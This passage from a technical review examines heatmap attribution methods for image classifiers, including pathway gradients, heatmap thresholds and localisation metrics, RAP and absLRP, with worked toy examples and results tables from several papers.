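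A pathway can also provide a heatmap. Khakzar and colleagues fix every neuron outside the pathway at its original activation and calculate the gradient of the class score through the remaining neurons. They call this the pathway gradient. Like PLRP, it blocks the backward pass at neurons below a cut-off, but it doesn't redistribute anything, and its pixel values don't sum to the class score.

They prove that the network with these fixed neurons is linear in some region around the picture, so the gradient is constant there. This guarantee is limited because the proof doesn't establish how large the region is, and an ordinary ReLU network is also linear in some small region around almost every picture. The practical case for the method therefore depends on the tests.

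One test destroyed pixels from least to most relevant and recorded how much the output changed. The other, remove and retrain (ROAR), destroyed the most relevant pixels in the training pictures and trained the network again. Without retraining, a score might fall only because the network had never seen damaged pictures. If accuracy stays high after retraining, the destroyed pixels were not important. The table gives the area under the curve for each test, and lower is better in both. The pictures come from CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), Birdsnap (bird species) and ImageNet. ROAR left out ImageNet because of the amount of retraining required.

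| Method | Least relevant first, CIFAR-10 | Least relevant first, Birdsnap | Least relevant first, ImageNet | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Gradient times input | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
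| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Calculating contributions for neurons works far better than calculating them for pixels. On ImageNet, the area for NeuronMCT is less than a quarter of that for gradient times input, which applies the same formula to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because removing one pixel of an object hardly changes the score when its neighbours contain the same information, whereas a neuron responds to a whole group of related pixels. Zero also has a clearer meaning for a neuron, since an output of zero indicates that the neuron's feature is absent, while a black pixel may be an important part of the picture.

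The advantage over Grad-CAM is less clear. Grad-CAM did slightly better than both unsmoothed versions in the ImageNet test and in ROAR on Birdsnap, although its maps are much coarser. Smoothing improved the pathway gradient in every column, so part of Grad-CAM's success may come from its smooth maps rather than from a better choice of pixels.

The table supports contribution as a basis for heatmaps but doesn't compare contribution with output preservation. Khakzar and colleagues made no heatmaps from the pruning-based pathways because they saw no point in explaining a prediction with pathways that lack the critical information. The evidence against output preservation therefore comes from the dead neurons and the generated pictures. The table also omits LRP and its composites, so it doesn't show whether the pathway gradient improves on them.

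### Choosing a cut-off by checking the output

Setting a threshold by raising it until the prediction changes and then going back one step can fail, as the dead neurons show. Removing neurons by setting them to zero may leave the output unchanged because other neurons have taken over. Fixing the removed neurons at their original activations, as the pathway gradient does, avoids this but makes the check useless, because the output for the same picture then stays the same at every cut-off, even if no neurons are left in the pathway.

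PLRP avoids the first problem because it takes all activations from one run of the intact network. A dead neuron contributes nothing, so any rule that distributes relevance according to contribution gives it none. Choosing p by rerunning the network with the pruned neurons set to zero would bring the problem back. It is safer to leave the network intact, change the pixels and check whether the heatmap predicts the effect, as in the faithfulness tests.

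Preserving one answer is also little evidence that the others are preserved. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports reduced networks that each recognise a single class with 90% fewer neurons in the higher layers. They recognised 98.6% of the pictures of their class but wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. Some of the removed neurons had apparently helped to rule out other classes, though they would seem almost irrelevant from the first figure alone.

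The reverse check removes the selected neurons instead of the rest. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) used LRP to find the most relevant neurons in each layer, then masked them. This changed 98.9% of the predictions on average across their experiments. The result shows that the predictions depended on the selected neurons, which an unchanged output after pruning the rest cannot show. But masking many active neurons will disturb any network, so the figure is meaningful only when compared with the effect of masking the same number of other neurons.

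Both checks are more useful when neurons are removed in order of their contributions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes how to do this for language models, using a score that borrows rules from LRP. On subject-verb agreement tasks, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on two tests, one of the selected neurons alone and one of the network without them.

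## Thresholds applied to the finished heatmap

Researchers can also apply a threshold after propagation has finished. The threshold separates the pixels that count as the object from the rest, turning the heatmap into a mask or bounding box that researchers can compare with a person's annotation. It doesn't change the propagation rule, but it can change which explanation method scores best.

### From heatmap to box

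To get a box from a heatmap, a program usually:

1. combines the values of the colour channels into one value per pixel;
2. normalises the values so that the largest is 1;
3. keeps the pixels at or above a cut-off τ;
4. finds the largest connected region of these pixels;
5. draws the smallest box around it.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The required value is usually 0.5, as in the ImageNet tests of CNN Fixations. A predicted box just passes if it covers exactly half of the true box and nothing else, or if it covers the whole true box and an equally large area outside it.

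Normalisation matters when relevance can be negative. Max normalisation divides by the largest value, so a pixel without relevance stays at 0. Min-max normalisation also moves the smallest value to 0:

ŝ = (s − min) / (max − min)

If relevance runs from −0.5 to 1 and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a pixel with zero relevance moves to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A threshold of 0.3 then keeps all the blank background. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead takes absolute values and divides them by the largest, which treats strong evidence against the class like strong evidence for it.

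*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that the best threshold differed between radar images. In one example, a threshold of 45% of the maximum produced a good box around the target. At 30% the box included too much background, and a threshold that was too high left out part of the target.

A percentile threshold avoids the normalisation because it keeps a fixed share of the pixels whatever their values, but this also fixes the size of the mask in advance. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, compares the top 25% of each heatmap with the annotated object. If an object fills 10% of the heatmap, even a perfect ranking can reach an IoU of at most 0.10/0.25 = 0.4.

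### Same ranking, different mask

Suppose four pixels have relevances of 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 keeps three of them. Squaring the values gives 1.0, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01, and the same threshold keeps only two, although the ranking has not changed. Squaring has the same effect here as raising the threshold from 0.3 to √0.3, or about 0.55.

When squaring the relevance values removes the third pixel from a three-pixel mask, the IoU falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if the object covers the first and third pixels, but rises from 2/3 to 1 if it covers the first two. A fixed cut-off therefore favours methods whose masks are about the right size. A low cut-off suits a method that concentrates relevance on a few pixels, because a high one would leave only the peaks, while a diffuse method needs a higher cut-off to exclude the background. One extreme pixel can also shrink the mask, because every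 value is divided by the maximum.

### Choe and colleagues on progress since CAM

This problem affected several years of research on weakly supervised localisation, which tries to find objects using networks trained only on class labels. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) examined it. CAM used a cut-off of 0.2, and a later method, CutMix, used 0.15. Other researchers searched for a good value, sometimes by checking results on the test images, or did not report one. Meanwhile, published accuracy on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

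To remove the effect of the cut-off, Choe and colleagues scored each method at its best one:

MaxBoxAcc = max_τ (share of pictures whose box at cut-off τ has an IoU of at least 0.5)

The same τ applies to all pictures and is chosen using the test annotations. The score therefore measures the best boxes that a single cut-off can give, which a user without annotations might not achieve. Squaring every normalised heatmap would leave the score unchanged, because the best cut-off would move from τ to τ². The score still penalises a method whose heatmaps are concentrated in some pictures and diffuse in others, since no single cut-off suits both.

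For datasets with masks, they used pixel average precision (PxAP). Lowering the cut-off step by step gives a series of values for precision and recall, and PxAP is the area under the resulting curve:

PxAP = Σ_l precision(τ_l) · ( recall(τ_l) − recall(τ_{l−1}) )

The researchers compared CAM with five later methods, most of which were meant to make CAM cover more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training pictures, and CutMix pastes patches from one picture into another. ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions inside the network during training. SPG trains the network with masks that it generates itself. The researchers tried 30 random settings for each method and used the same small set of annotated pictures to choose among them. The table gives percentages averaged over three networks, VGG, Inception and ResNet-50.

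| Method | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| SPG | 63.5 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| ADL | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| CutMix | 63.8 | 68.4 | 59.5 |
| Blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Localiser trained on the annotated pictures | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The best average improvement over CAM was 0.2 percentage points, so better heatmaps did not account for most of the apparent progress. Choe and colleagues mention differences in cut-offs, annotations and training as other sources. Many earlier papers had also counted a box as correct only if the network named the right class, so a better classifier could raise the localisation score.

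The last two rows are baselines for comparison. A blob in the middle of every picture gets more than half of the ImageNet boxes right, without using the picture or a network. Its width makes no difference because the best cut-off adjusts to it. The annotated pictures were more useful for training a localiser directly than for choosing the settings of a weakly supervised method.

The researchers argue that some annotations are unavoidable because class labels alone may not determine where the object is. If a patch of water is stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch showing the duck's feet, every threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Keeping the water is an error when the goal is to locate ducks, but it may be correct when the goal is to explain the classifier.

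*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version by the same team, introduced a stricter measure. MaxBoxAccV2 averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and uses the boxes around all connected regions, not just the largest. CAM now had the best average. Replacing min-max normalisation with max normalisation changed some results noticeably, widening ACoL's average deficit from 3.7 points to 5.4, so normalisation still matters even when the best cut-off is chosen.

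The extended version also tested explanation methods, though not LRP. On OpenImages, the average PxAP was 60.5 for CAM, 57.5 for integrated gradients, 54.8 for plain gradients and 46.7 for the centre blob. (The running text gives slightly different averages for the gradient methods but also ranks them below CAM.) The gradient maps were noisy and sharply peaked, so Choe and colleagues blurred them heavily before scoring them. PxAP therefore depends on how the heatmap is prepared, even though it considers every cut-off.

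### Cut-offs in research since 2020

The protocol is still in use. *TeD-Loc* (2025), for example, follows it and tests its maps at multiple thresholds. But some of the numbers from 2020 are out of date, and MaxBoxAcc has become too easy on CUB. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes a published MaxBoxAcc score of 98.45% on CUB, while localisation measured by plain IoU reached only 73.12%. MaxBoxAcc also gives a box with an IoU of 49.9% a score of zero, the same as a box with an IoU of 1%.

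*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) shows the effect on rankings most clearly. Aksoy compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 trained to tell melanoma from other lesions. She measured the IoU between the thresholded heatmap and the outline of the lesion at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under the curve. The table shows five of the methods.

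| Method | IoU, cut at 0.3 | IoU, cut at 0.5 | IoU, cut at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

XRAI, which assigns relevance to whole regions, has the highest IoU at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. LIME, which estimates the effect of hiding image segments, rises from fourth at 0.3 to first at 0.7 because its IoU is the same at every threshold while the others' IoU falls. A map whose pixels are all either 0 or 1 would produce this constant IoU.

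Aksoy recommends the area under the curve, which does not require choosing a single threshold but still depends on the scale of the values. In the four-pixel example, with the object on the first and third pixels, the area is 0.50 for the original values and 0.47 for their squares. Aksoy's study covers only one dataset and one network.

In medical imaging, fixed cut-offs can stay in use for years. ChestX-ray14, a 2017 benchmark for finding signs of disease in chest X-rays, cuts heatmaps at 60 and 180 on a scale from 0 to 255. *CLARiTy* (2025) criticises these values as uncalibrated to the model or the data. It uses one cut-off for the core of a finding and a lower one for its extent, and fits both on annotated validation images. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) similarly used held-out annotations to choose a percentile for its normalisation.

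*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) argues that a score on this benchmark means little unless the researchers state their cut-off and their rule for turning masks into boxes, which few do. It recommends comparing methods at the same box area instead of the same cut-off. It also warns against dividing the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone, a common alternative to IoU, because a tiny box anywhere inside the true one would get a perfect score.

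The same paper compared heatmaps with same-sized controls based only on typical positions. The standard ways of extracting a location beat these controls on only two to four of seven informative findings. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) likewise recommends comparing with the best trivial control rather than a random map, since objects tend to be in the middle of photographs. By this standard, a new propagation rule should at least beat the centre blob.

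### Measures that need no cut-off

Relevance mass accuracy, the share of relevance inside the object's outline, needs no threshold but still depends on the scale of the values. Relevance rank accuracy depends only on their order. If the object has K pixels, one takes the K most relevant pixels of the picture and counts how many lie on the object:

rank accuracy = (number of top K pixels on the object) / K

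Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced both measures in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The next table shows both measures for the four-pixel example, again with the object on the first and third pixels.

| Measure | Values 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | Their squares |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, cut at 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| IoU, best cut | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.68 | 0.77 |
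| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Squaring the heatmap halves the IoU at the fixed threshold but raises the mass accuracy, because it gives a larger share of the relevance to the strongest pixel, which lies on the object.

Mass accuracy is also more sensitive to outliers than rank accuracy. Suppose an object has 100 pixels with a relevance of 1 each, and a single pixel outside it has a relevance of 100. Mass accuracy is 0.5, while rank accuracy is 0.99. Which measure is better depends on whether that pixel is noise or really accounts for half of the score.

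Rank accuracy does use a cut-off, set for each picture so that the resulting mask is as large as the object. A rank accuracy of r therefore corresponds to an IoU of r/(2 − r). A user who doesn't know the object's size couldn't create this mask. For very sparse heatmaps, rank accuracy also depends on how the program breaks ties. If only 10 pixels have any relevance and all of them lie on an object of 100 pixels, mass accuracy is 1, but the other 90 places in the top 100 go to pixels tied at zero.

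### CLEVR-XAI

Localisation measures are valid only if the network used the object, which is hard to verify for photographs. Arras and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 pictures in which 3 to 10 simple shapes lie on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and chooses one of 28 answers. The background contains no information, and the question determines which object matters.

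The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve comparing or counting several objects. The researchers trained a Relation Network, which combines a small convolutional network with a module that compares pairs of positions in the picture. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average accuracies for correctly answered simple questions. The last column counts relevance on any of the objects.

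| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients puts nearly all its relevance on objects but is worse than LRP at finding the right object. Grad-CAM does badly, partly because its maps are coarse and many of the objects are small. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as for the gradient.

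The best LRP variant used z-plus in every hidden layer and a special rule at the input. Composites with the epsilon rule in the last three layers did equally well or slightly worse, and epsilon throughout did very poorly. On PASCAL VOC, by contrast, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that z-plus throughout was the worst LRP variant. This may be because the question already changes the activations before propagation begins, so less depends on z-plus to distinguish the objects. The result may therefore not carry over to ordinary image classifiers.

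To check their assumption that the network relies on the target object, Arras and colleagues tested colour questions separately, since only the object shows its colour. LRP's mass accuracy (0.87) and rank accuracy (0.73) hardly changed. The scores also depend on the network. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the network's confidence was very high, so a score below 1 is not entirely due to the explanation.

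The absolute figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose each method's settings on the benchmark. They also tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and reported the best. For mass accuracy, the best ones summed the squared channel values. Squaring can raise mass accuracy without improving the ranking, as the four-pixel example shows. But LRP also leads on rank accuracy, so its first place does not depend on squaring.

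A high localisation score does not guarantee faithfulness, even if the score involves no cut-off. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) shows this for medical images by setting all relevance outside the annotated region to zero, which makes mass accuracy perfect by construction. But when the researchers replaced pixels in order of relevance, the classifier's confidence did not fall as steeply as expected of a perfect explanation on any dataset. The classifiers may have used pixels outside the region, or the replacement test may be unreliable.

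### Why a final cut cannot replace pruning during propagation

Thresholding an ordinary LRP heatmap takes less computation than pruned LRP, but it doesn't have the same effect in general. A cut-off on the finished heatmap can only remove the weakest pixels, while removing neurons during propagation can change which pixels are weakest.

Suppose one neuron has a relevance of 7 and passes 5 to the first pixel and 2 to the third. Three other neurons have a relevance of 1 each and pass all of it to the second pixel.

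| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished heatmap | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Cut at 2.5 in the finished heatmap | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak neurons removed first, total restored | 7.14 | 0 | 2.86 |

No cut-off on the finished heatmap can keep the third pixel while removing the second. Let R be the vector of neuron relevances, M the matrix of the shares that neurons pass to pixels, and T the operation that sets small values to zero. Thresholding the finished heatmap gives T(M R), whereas pruning the neurons first gives M T(R). These generally differ because T is not linear.

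In this example, thresholding the finished heatmap is better than pruning for finding which pixels matter most in total. The second pixel accounts for more of the score than the third, but its relevance passes through three weak neurons, and pruning discards all of them. Pruning is more suitable if you regard weak neurons as noise.

Thresholding the finished heatmap also differs from pruning neurons when some relevance is negative. If a pixel receives 3 from one neuron and −2.9 from another, its final relevance is 0.1, and almost any threshold removes it. Pruning the second neuron would leave the pixel with 3. The finished heatmap contains only the sum, so this pixel looks the same as one that received 0.1 from a single neuron.

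## Weighing contributions by absolute size: RAP and absLRP

Thresholds remove small relevances after a propagation rule has distributed them. Two other methods change how relevance is distributed, giving more weight to a contribution's absolute size than the usual rules do. The older one, Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), was developed in response to a criticism of the alpha-beta rule, which distributes positive and negative evidence separately.

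Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, explained VGG-16's output for a picture of a dog twice, once using only the positive evidence and once using only the negative. Both heatmaps highlighted the same parts of the dog. When the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 combined the two kinds of evidence, most of the relevance on the dog cancelled out. This left small positive and negative spots scattered side by side, which made the heatmap hard to read.

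### A busy neuron with no relevance

Nam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of two layers, in which all weights have the same absolute size and darker neurons have higher activations. The drawing has no numbers, so we choose some that fit it. Suppose neurons X, Y and Z have activations of 4, 2 and 4 and feed two upper neurons, A and B, through weights of 1 or −1. A receives contributions of 4, 2 and −4, while B receives −4, 2 and 4, so both have an activation of 2. Let A have a relevance of 9 and B a relevance of 12.

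| | X | Y | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, from A | 12 | 6 | −9 | 9 |
| Alpha-beta, from B | −12 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Alpha-beta, total | 0 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| RAP, before the shift | 10.8 | 7 | 11.6 | 29.4 |
| RAP, final | 8 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 21 |

Neuron X is as active as any other in its layer, but the alpha-beta rule assigns it zero relevance. Nam and colleagues argue that its relevance should be high because it strongly affects the activations above it.

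They correctly treat X as important, but the size of its role doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the score. Suppose the class score is 4.5 times A's activation plus 6 times B's, which comes to 21. Setting X to zero switches A off and raises B from 2 to 6, so the score rises to 36, which means X was lowering it. The alpha-beta rule gives X a relevance of 0 and RAP gives it 8, so neither shows this effect. The basic rule gives it −6, which at least has the right sign.

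### The steps of RAP

RAP starts at the output by rescaling the contributions of the neurons in the layer below to take account of the bias. It then replaces them by their absolute values, scaled so that the total stays the same:

R′_i = |R_i| · Σ_k R_k / Σ_k |R_k|

In the four-neuron example, the contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −2 sum to 8 and their absolute values sum to 12, so the neurons receive relevances of 4, 2, 0.67 and 1.33. The neuron that lowered the score now has twice the relevance of the one that raised it by 1. RAP divides relevance by absolute size only once, but from then on it no longer distinguishes support for the class from opposition to it.

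In each layer below, RAP passes an upper neuron's relevance to the positive contributors in the same way as z-plus. It also gives the negative contributors an extra amount, ν_j, which depends on how much of the upper neuron's input was negative:

ν_j = R_j · Σ_k |z_kj⁻| / Σ_k |z_kj|

R̄_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ · R_j + z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ · ν_j )

The second fraction divides one negative number by another, so it is positive. A negative contributor thus gains relevance if the upper neuron's relevance is positive. The layer now has too much relevance in total, and RAP subtracts the excess in equal parts from all Γ neurons with a nonzero activation:

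R_i = R̄_i − (1/Γ) Σ_j ν_j

In the toy network, A passes relevance of 6 to X and 3 to Y. Four tenths of A's input was negative, so A also passes 0.4 · 9 = 3.6 to Z. B likewise passes 4 to Y and 8 to Z, plus an extra 4.8 to X. The excess is 3.6 + 4.8 = 8.4, so X, Y and Z each lose 2.8.

The subtraction restores conservation, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. The positive and negative relevances can still both grow in magnitude, as long as the increases cancel.

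For the pixels, RAP uses a rule from earlier work on LRP that replaces the contribution x_i w_ij with

x_i w_ij − l w_ij⁺ − h w_ij⁻

where l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values. This term is never negative, because it measures a pixel's distance from l when the weight is positive and from h when the weight is negative. A pixel with value zero can therefore receive relevance, which it can't under the basic rule.

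### What a negative value means

The subtraction separates object from background. Neurons that respond to the object tend to make large contributions, and RAP gives them a lot of relevance whatever the sign of those contributions. Neurons that respond weakly to the background get little relevance, so subtracting the same amount from each neuron pushes some of them below zero. RAP then propagates this negative relevance back, layer by layer, to the background pixels.

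RAP thus effectively applies a threshold that users don't have to set, equal to the amount subtracted from each neuron. If all upper relevances are positive and there are no biases, an active ReLU neuron must have received more positive than negative input, so ν_j is less than half of R_j. The threshold is therefore less than a third of the average relevance before the subtraction. Pruning would set neurons below the threshold to zero, but RAP gives them negative values.

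A negative value therefore no longer means evidence against the class. Nam and colleagues say that their criterion is the amount of a contribution, "not the direction", and they describe negative relevance as low priority. The difference is clear in the earlier example, where contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −9.9 nearly cancel and the upper neuron has a relevance of 8.

| Rule | Contribution 6 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 1 | Contribution −9.9 | Sum |
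|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 480 | 240 | 80 | −792 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 | −8 | 8 |
| RAP | 3.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 8 |

RAP avoids the huge shares that the basic rule produces, because the terms in each of its denominators cannot cancel out. But the only negative share goes to a neuron that supported the activation, and the neuron that opposed it most strongly gets the second-largest positive share. Viewers used to LRP could easily misread the heatmap, because both methods conventionally show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue.

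A neuron with low priority can still be important to the score. In the toy network, RAP ranks Y last, but Y is the only neuron that supports both A and B. Setting Y to zero would switch both off and reduce the score from 21 to 0. The numbers are invented, so they show only that this can happen.

### How Nam and colleagues tested RAP

The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with images from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2012. Nam and colleagues compared RAP with the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and two versions of the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0 and α = 2, β = 1). For VGG-16 on ImageNet they added pattern attribution, a method developed for that network.

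The RAP paper uses three kinds of measure: the ratio of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it, the overlap with a segmentation mask, and the effect of destroying regions of the picture. It reports a sizable lead for RAP on all three. It also reports that, on visual inspection, most of the heatmaps for the validation images of both datasets were similarly satisfactory.

Two of the three measures reward a heatmap for placing relevance on the object, and RAP by design tends to make background relevance negative. Its advantage on those two measures is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. The visual check has the same problem, more severely, because Nam and colleagues expected negative relevance to mark the parts of the image unrelated to the prediction. A heatmap that shows the background in blue, as negative, then counts as correct even if the background raised the class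 score.

### The rule of absLRP

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, accept the cancellation argument but object to RAP's solution. They consider the equal subtraction arbitrary. They also criticise z-plus, which RAP uses for the positive contributors, because it normalises each upper neuron's contributions separately and so loses track of how large they were. Their own rule, absLRP, is

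R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / ( |Σ_k z_kj| + ε ) ) R_j

It keeps only the positive contributions, as z-plus does, but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's net input.

The paper's toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons whose activations add up to the output. The weights from x₁ and x₂ to the first hidden neuron are 2 and −1. The weights to the second vary, but in every version both hidden neurons have an activation of 1. The table gives the relevances of x₁ and x₂, scaled so their absolute values add up to 1. This report adds the column for the basic rule to the paper's comparison.

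| Weights to the second hidden neuron | Z-plus | absLRP | Basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −5 and 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | −0.38, 0.63 |
| −17 and 18 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.47, 0.53 |

The change in the weights doesn't affect the z-plus result. When the second neuron's weights are −5 and 6, absLRP gives x₂ three times as much relevance as x₁, because the positive contributions are 6 from x₂ and 2 from x₁. The basic rule also ranks x₂ higher, but it shows that x₁ lowered the output overall. If x₁ were zero, the output would rise from 2 to 6. absLRP drops negative contributions, so it doesn't show this effect.

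Relevance is not conserved. With contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −2 and a relevance of 8, the shares are 6, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. If the negative contribution is −9.9, they add up to 800. This is less alarming than it looks, because in a plain ReLU network the division cancels below the output layer, much as it does in the basic rule. For an active neuron, the net input (with the bias) equals its activation. If we again write q for relevance divided by activation, and ignore ε, the rule becomes

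q_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ q_j

where the sum runs over the active upper neurons. Gradients follow the same formula with w_ij in place of w_ij⁺. Above the pixels, absLRP is therefore gradient times input with all negative weights set to zero, apart from its starting values at the output.

### Contrasting the classes

To make the heatmap depend on the class, absLRP starts with a relevance of 1 for the target class and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the number of classes. Vukadin and colleagues took the idea from contrastive LRP (cLRP), which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2018. As in contrastive excitation backprop, the relevance of neurons that support all classes alike roughly cancels out. Negative relevance here marks parts of the picture that favour other classes over the target.

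At the output layer, the division by the net input doesn't cancel. The rule divides each class's starting value by the absolute value of its score, so classes with a score near zero get a large weight. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a class with a score of 0.01 would count as heavily as a target class with a score of 10. R-LRP, the subject of the next section, removes unstable divisions of this kind.

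### Residual networks and vision transformers

Vukadin and colleagues apply the same rule to every operation in ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, a vision transformer. At the end of a residual block, they apply it once for each of the two terms added there. Where the two branches split, they add the relevances that arrive from both. They treat batch normalisation as two separate layers.

Attention layers multiply queries by keys to calculate the attention weights, then multiply those weights by the values. For each product, absLRP makes a separate backward pass for each factor and adds up the results, whereas AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors to conserve the total. In the softmax and normalisation layers, absLRP treats the denominators as constants.

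Relevance then continues down to the pixels, whereas most explanations of vision transformers stop at the patches into which the network divides the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, stopping at the patches gives a map of only 14 by 14 values.

### A score with several components

The paper also introduces Global Attribution Evaluation (GAE), which combines several properties of a heatmap in one number, because separate averages would not show whether a method is both faithful and well localised on the same picture. GAE uses only the positive part of each heatmap and multiplies two scores, local consistency and contrastiveness.

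Local consistency has a robustness part and a faithfulness part. The program sets pixels to zero in ten steps, once starting with the most influential and once with the least influential. It doesn't use the heatmap to choose them, as pixel-flipping does, but takes the absolute value of gradient times input, recalculated at each step. After each step it records the class score and creates a new heatmap, A_t, whose similarity to the original heatmap A₀ is

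sim_t = 1 − ‖A₀ − A_t‖ / ( ‖A₀‖ + ‖A_t‖ )

where ‖A‖ is the sum of the absolute values in A. The robustness part is high if the heatmap changes along with the score. If d_o is the gap between the two series of scores, relative to the original score, and d_A is the gap between the two series of similarities, then

LC_R = 1 − 2 ‖d_o − d_A‖ / ( ‖d_o‖ + ‖d_A‖ )

To compute the faithfulness part, LC_F, the program sums the gradient-times-input maps over all steps of each series and subtracts one sum from the other. The sign of the result divides the picture into areas of high and low impact. LC_F is the share of relevance in high-impact areas minus the share in low-impact areas, so a heatmap with 70% of its relevance in high-impact areas gets 0.4. Local consistency is the average of LC_R and LC_F, or zero if the average is negative.

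To measure contrastiveness, the program places the picture in a mosaic with three others and produces a heatmap for that picture's class. Relevance in the picture's own quarter counts as positive and relevance in the other quarters as negative, with an allowance for pictures of similar classes. If the other pictures are unrelated, a heatmap with 80% of its relevance in the correct quarter scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An even spread would give 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which counts as zero.

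### Results for absLRP

Vukadin and colleagues tested pretrained networks on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2012. The table gives GAE scores for the two convolutional networks. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and contrastive RAP adds a cLRP-style contrast between classes to RAP.

| Method | VGG-16, ImageNet | VGG-16, VOC | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
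| absLRP | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.272 | 0.251 |
| cLRP | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.283 | 0.266 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| RAP | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Contrastive RAP | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | not tested | not tested |
| Z-plus | 0.001 | 0.002 | not tested | not tested |

absLRP leads on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 cLRP scores slightly higher, but a statistical test could not confirm the difference. Vukadin and colleagues suspect that ResNet-50 is less prone to the problem in their toy network, though they don't know why.

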